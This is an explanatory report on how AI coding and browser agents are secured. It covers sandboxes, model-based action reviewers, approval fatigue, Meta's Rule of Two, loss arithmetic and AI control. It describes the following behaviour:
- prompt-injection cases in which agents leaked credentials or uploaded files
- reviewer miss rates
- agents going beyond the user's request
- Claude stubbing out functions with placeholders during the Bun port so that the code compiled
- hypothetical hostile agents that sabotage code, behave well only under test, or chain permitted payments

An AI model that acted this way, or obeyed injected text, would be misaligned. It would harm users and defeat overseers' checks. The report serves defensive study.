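Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention to these requests. Users approved about 93% of them, according to Anthropic's usage data.

Anthropic then added a sandbox. By default, a command inside it can write only to the project's folder and contact only approved domains. Commands that stay within these limits can run without approval, which reduced permission prompts by 84%.

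Claude Code's sandboxing documentation lists the sandbox's gaps. The sandbox confines commands but not the agent's own file tools or its control of the screen. Commands can still read most of the computer by default, so they could find an access token in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did. The network limit might stop the agent from using the token. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless somebody has changed that setting. Claude can also ask the user for permission to run a command outside the sandbox.

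Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with review by a language model. Searches and edits within the project go ahead unchecked. The model reviews riskier actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first blocked. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

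The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something.

In the same early tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the reviewer with attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell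 from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs made ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios.

| Models | Attack success rate per attempt, permission checks off | Attack success rate per attempt, automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
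| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so there were very few left for auto mode to stop. For Sol, automatic review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In Anthropic's harder browser test, by contrast, most of Claude Opus 4.8's protection came from added safeguards. Such safeguards contribute more when attacks are strong enough to get past the model.

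Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Chrome: limits on websites

Chrome's agent works in a browser where the user may be logged in to email, a bank and several shops. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that moves between sites could carry data across. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits this risk.

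Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and put the ingredients in a grocer's online cart. The recipe site would be read-only, while the grocer's site would be read-writable, so the agent could also click and type there. The user's email would be in neither group, so a malicious comment under the recipe couldn't get the agent to open it. A separate check, which has no access to the content of the pages, determines which sites the task needs. Google's first version tracked only the read-writable sites.

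An injection in a product review on the grocer's site could still lead the agent to order something the user didn't want. A second model, the "User Alignment Critic", therefore compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. It judges only a description of the action and, like Claude Code's reviewer, doesn't see the untrusted text.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps. It uses a fixed list to require confirmation before the agent visits sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent needs permission to sign in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to stop before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes explicit human approval as a requirement for every high-stakes action.

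Site limits work well in the recipe example but would do little for the invoice agent. It needs both the mailbox and the bank, so its list of allowed sites would include both. The critic and the employee would have to catch the forged invoice.

### Approval fatigue

All three products request the user's approval when their automatic checks aren't enough. People who see too many requests stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. A permission system can then let a harmful action through even when it works as designed.

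Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

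Developers at work don't seem very careful either, although they have more reason to be than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects. By Anthropic's later count, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users do read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

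Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of the rest).

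Many prompts also lack the information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't tell what the script will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that is safe on its own can be dangerous in combination with earlier ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone.

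People approve too much for reasons besides fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
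|---|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decided which actions needed approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The participants with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions, though eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. The people who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about, though an unrequested extra such as a lounge pass can look helpful. Reducing the number of prompts may prevent fatigue, but it doesn't improve people's decisions.

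### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Instead of judging each action, a developer can restrict the combination of powers an agent has. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an unattended agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
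- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Willison's lethal trifecta concerned data leaks, while property C (changing state or communicating externally) also covers actions such as payments and deletions. Meta's example is Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. The developer could remove property A (processing untrusted input) by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or property B (access to sensitive systems or private data) by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could remove C by allowing replies only to trusted recipients or only after a person approves the draft.

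The rule forbids some of the most useful unattended tasks. The invoice agent reads strangers' attachments, has access to the bank and sends payments, so it has all three properties. An agent that answers customers' emails using their account records also has all three, as does one that reads public bug reports and repairs a production system. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits badly with background tasks, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

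An agent with all three properties needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Asking an employee to approve every payment is weak supervision, given the evidence on fatigue. A fixed check against the supplier list would verify the account number more reliably, and the employee could then concentrate on unusual amounts.

Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. Simon Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. If an agent reads web pages and can edit a public wiki, an attacker could get it to fill the wiki with spam. The rule also isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only B and C, a combination the rule allows.

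### What does each strategy save?

A hypothetical company's agent faces *N* = 10,000 attacks a year. Each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and each success costs the company *d* dollars, so the expected annual loss is *Npd* dollars. Hardening the agent reduces *p*, while a limit in the environment, such as a maximum payment, reduces *d*.

| Protection | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
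|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Hardening | 0.1% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Cap on losses | 1% | $50 | $5,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | $50 | $500 |

The cap does better here only because the example assumes that it cuts losses a hundredfold, while hardening cuts successful attacks tenfold. A real cap might also block legitimate payments, and the comparison should include them.

The value of each measure depends on whether the other is already in place. Hardening saves $450,000 a year on its own but only $4,500 once the cap exists. If it cost $20,000 a year, it would be an excellent investment for a company without the cap and a poor one for a company with it.

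### When multiplication misleads

The $500 figure assumes that the cap always holds. Let *q* be the probability that it fails in an attack that has already fooled the model, and let *c* be the capped loss. The expected loss is then *Np*[(1 − *q*)*c* + *qd*]. With hardening and a cap that fails 1% of the time, this comes to $995. But the attacks that fool a hardened model may be the cleverest, and so the most likely to defeat the cap too. If half of them do, the expected loss is $25,250, about 50 times the $500 estimate.

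In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, human testers were less likely to refuse the commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

A single trick can also defeat several protections at once. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Training against injected text didn't help because the request came from the user, and a reviewer that relies on the user's messages has the same weakness. Blocking the outgoing connection would have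 prevented the leak. Anthropic has since added leaks of secrets to a category that auto mode is meant never to approve.

Limits on outgoing connections can also be set wrongly. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. Outside researchers hid instructions in a file, along with the key to another Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox worked as designed, but its designers had approved Anthropic's address without considering everything an agent could do there.

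The other problem is that people may give a safer agent more power. If the company responds to the lower success rate by letting its hardened agent make payments of $50,000 instead of $5,000, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × $50,000, or $500,000, the same as before the hardening. This can still be sensible if the larger payments are useful enough.

Permissions do seem to grow this way. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more independence tended to review the agents' actions less, and found no sign that these developers used more safeguards to compensate. Their survey can't show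 that better models caused the drop in review.

### Where should the next unit of effort go?

As long as the two factors are independent, halving either one halves the expected loss, so a company should start with whichever is easier to halve. For most companies that use agents, that will be the loss per success, because they can set a payment limit within a day but can't retrain the model, only switch to a more robust one.

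Limits should come first when a single failure could ruin the company or couldn't be undone, even if hardening would save more on average. Anthropic likewise advises builders to contain the agent before steering the model. Limits should also come first when the harm is easy to define in a rule, or when the company is about to give the agent more access.

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's browser safeguards cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.5% of attempts. Those safeguards are part of Anthropic's products, and a company that builds its own agent through the API doesn't get them, so it has a particular reason to check the software it puts around the model.

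Hardening the agent is the better next step when it needs broad permissions that nobody can narrow without making it useless. The same is true when the remaining harm comes from permitted actions, such as writing a misleading summary or choosing a poor product, because a rule can't easily separate these from good work. If a company already limits its agent tightly but the agent keeps making small, harmful mistakes, a better model will probably help more than another limit.

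If employees approve nearly every request, asking them to approve more is probably wasted effort. The company could let the agent take reversible actions without asking, block actions it should never take, and save human approval for the few decisions that an employee has the time and knowledge to judge. For people who can't read commands, Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary that they can't dismiss with a click.

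## Does growing AI ability favour one strategy over the other?

Growing AI ability changes the case for each strategy in four ways. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others still rest mostly on argument.

| Effect | Strategy it would favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use existing software better and resist more attacks | Hardening | Measured |
| AI finds more flaws in software, including software that restricts agents | Depends on how quickly people fix the flaws | Measured for software in general, conjecture for wrappers |
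| AI makes software cheaper to rewrite | Redesign | Measured for rewrites, conjecture for new permissions and for proofs |
| An abler agent might pursue bad aims of its own | Redesign, but researchers disagree | Mostly conjecture |

### Better use of existing software

Hu and colleagues note that a task on a screen can take 50 to 200 steps. Over that many steps, a small gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *r*ⁿ.

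| Accuracy per step | 100 clicks | 5 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.5% |

The advantage of the tool calls shrinks from 58 percentage points to 9. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. Still, the figures are consistent with recent tests in which agents did about as well with a screen as with text commands.

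Hu and colleagues also give a reason to expect further progress. Software can often check whether a task on a screen succeeded, for example by looking for a confirmed database transaction, so developers can train agents by trial and reward. But they also suggest that screen use may be a stage on the way to software built for agents.

Resistance to prompt injection also improved during 2026, though Dziemian and colleagues found that it depended more on a developer's training methods than on a model's general ability.

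These gains weaken the case for new interfaces more than the case for narrow permissions, because an agent that always clicks the right button can still be fooled into paying a forged invoice.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The ability that makes agents good programmers also makes them good at finding flaws in programs. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

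The security company VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its review of Anthropic's work, that 93,450 software vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by early November. VulnCheck attributes 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, and has found that attackers exploited two of those. Other companies and researchers also use AI to find flaws, so AI's share is probably larger.

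Project Glasswing gives an idea of how well repairs keep up. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares those totals with VulnCheck's criticism of the project.

| Open-source flaws, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
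|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, so the share may rise. The table also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

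VulnCheck counts far fewer repairs, 217, because it includes only flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. By that count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick considers its reading of the figures too harsh, but both find that checking reports is a heavy burden on maintainers.

Human review is the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had a list of 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of them. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. According to VulnCheck, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had not yet assessed the other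 nine.

AI can also write the repairs, but not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under various conditions (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers, who work for the password company 1Password, recommend that engineers who know the code closely supervise the models. Newer models may do better.

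Sandboxes and reference monitors are software too, and agents have got around restrictions in tests and in real use. Suppose a wrapper contains *k* flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defenders fix each one in time with probability *f*. If the flaws are independent, the probability that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − [1 − *a*(1 − *f*)]ᵏ.

With *a* at 10% and *f* at 50%, that probability is about 10% for a small monitor with two flaws and 92% for a large program with 50. If better AI raises *a* to 50%, the defenders have to raise *f* to 90% to keep these probabilities the same. The numbers are invented, but they show why growing AI ability favours keeping the restricting software small. They also show that AI that finds flaws helps the defenders only if someone repairs those flaws.

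### What does it cost to rewrite software now?

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did this with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
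2. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.
3. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They fixed failures until Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, passed on every platform.

Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days. At one point Claude was getting code to compile by replacing the difficult functions with placeholders, and he had to change its instructions.

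GitHub's port was slower and more gradual. The Copilot runtime is the software that runs GitHub's AI agents, including their tools and MCP servers. Its lead engineer describes the port in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the port, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, stresses the role of Toub's colleagues and adds that no person read all of the new code.

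| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human labour | One engineer supervising | About three weeks of the lead engineer's time, plus colleagues who reviewed the work and connected it to other software |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

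The estimates in the last row come from the engineers who led the ports. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert` check, while Rust removes a `debug_assert!` check and the code inside it from release builds. One such check contained code that a feature of Bun's development server needed, so the feature worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in release builds. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one, including memory leaks and crashes.

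A safer programming language doesn't prevent logic errors. Auditors found 113 problems in the Rust versions of Ubuntu's basic commands, but no memory errors, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). One flaw let the command for deleting files bypass a safeguard that stops it from erasing the whole system.

### Would cheaper code mean safer permissions?

Both ports kept the program's behaviour the same, so that behaviour served as the specification. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites especially suitable for AI, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. New permissions are harder because they are meant to change what the system does. A bank's existing tests can confirm that ordinary payments still work but can't show which payments a supplier-only login should refuse.

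Even so, the saving could matter. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year comes to $750,000. The port cost roughly a quarter of that, including his time. In the earlier example of signed payment mandates, supporting the mandates cost the bank $500,000 a year, and it broke even if half its customers had suitable agents. If AI cut that cost to a quarter, or $125,000, the bank would break even with one customer in eight.

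Cheaper code wouldn't remove the other obstacles to adoption. The bank would still need suppliers and agent developers to support the same standard. Amazon can already afford to build a login for outside agents, so lower programming costs probably wouldn't lead it to build one.

### Has AI lowered the price of verified software?

A proof gives much stronger assurance than tests, but it has been expensive. Klein and colleagues estimate that the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years in total, including tool development. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $5 million for 8,700 lines of code, or about $575 a line. Using AI to port Bun cost about 31 cents a line.

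Writing proofs is a good task for AI because a small program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model or even read the proof. This would avoid the kind of bottleneck that slows Glasswing, where people have to judge each report.

People would still have to read the specification, because a proof of the wrong property is useless. It is fairly easy to specify precisely that the monitor never approves a payment to an account not on the supplier list. It is much harder to specify that the monitor approves only bills the company really owes, because that depends on facts outside the computer.

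Omar and colleagues plan to use AI in this way for Bastion, their proposed system for restricting agents. A verified component would check each command that an agent proposes. People would prove that the permissions have the intended effect, with help from AI systems that write proofs. One aim is to prove that an agent has no hidden route to anything the policy didn't grant.

The Bun and GitHub ports don't show whether such proofs have become cheap, because their developers relied on tests and reviews rather than proofs. A better measure would be the full cost of building a kernel or reference monitor with an AI-written proof, including the human work on its specification. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance among AI security priorities.

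### What if the agent itself has bad aims?

A deceived agent is still trying to do what its user wants, but an agent with bad aims of its own could understand the request perfectly and work against it. Anthropic reports that it doesn't currently see agents doing this in practice, so the debate relies mainly on argument rather than observed cases.

Such an agent would make test results less informative, because it would have a reason to behave well during a test if it could tell the test from real use. A low attack success rate wouldn't rule out such an agent either, because it measures how well an agent resists outsiders, not what the agent itself is trying to do.

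A limit enforced outside the agent holds whether the agent is fooled, mistaken or hostile. If a monitor allows only the actions in a set *A*, and action *x* would cause a loss of *L*(*x*), no single action can cause a loss greater than the largest *L*(*x*) for *x* in *A*. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues took the possibility of a hostile agent seriously enough to rank the study of AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

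Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote that paper, works on AI control, which is research into ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and assumed it might hide flaws in them on purpose. The weaker but more trusted GPT-3.5 checked or edited the programs, and people could examine only a few. The best of these methods made sabotage much harder while keeping most of the stronger model's usefulness.

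One objection is that limits contain errors. An honest agent might never come across them, but a hostile one could search for them during every task, and the progress in finding flaws suggests that it would get better at this. It could also combine permitted actions in the most harmful way. For instance, if the invoice agent may pay up to $5,000 to each of 200 listed suppliers, it could send out $1 million in an afternoon without breaking a rule. A weekly limit on the total would prevent this, but the designers would have to foresee the problem.

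Another objection is that the most useful agents need broad authority. A rule can specify which payments are forbidden, but an agent that writes software can do harm through the code itself, which no supplier list would catch. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that restricting a highly capable AI could only be temporary, and that people would eventually have to get its aims right. On this view, training matters more as AI improves, although today's training against prompt injection addresses a different problem.

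The two ports show how much people already rely on AI's intentions. Claude Code has run on the rewritten Bun since June 2026, and GitHub's agents run on the rewritten Copilot runtime, so AI wrote much of the software that now runs AI agents. Sumner read a lot of Bun's new code himself, but copies of Claude reviewed every line that other copies wrote. Separate reviewers are sensible for catching honest mistakes, but they would protect much less against bad aims that all the copies shared. Nothing suggests that this happened with Bun. A reviewing model from another developer would be more independent, and a machine-checked proof wouldn't depend on any model's aims.
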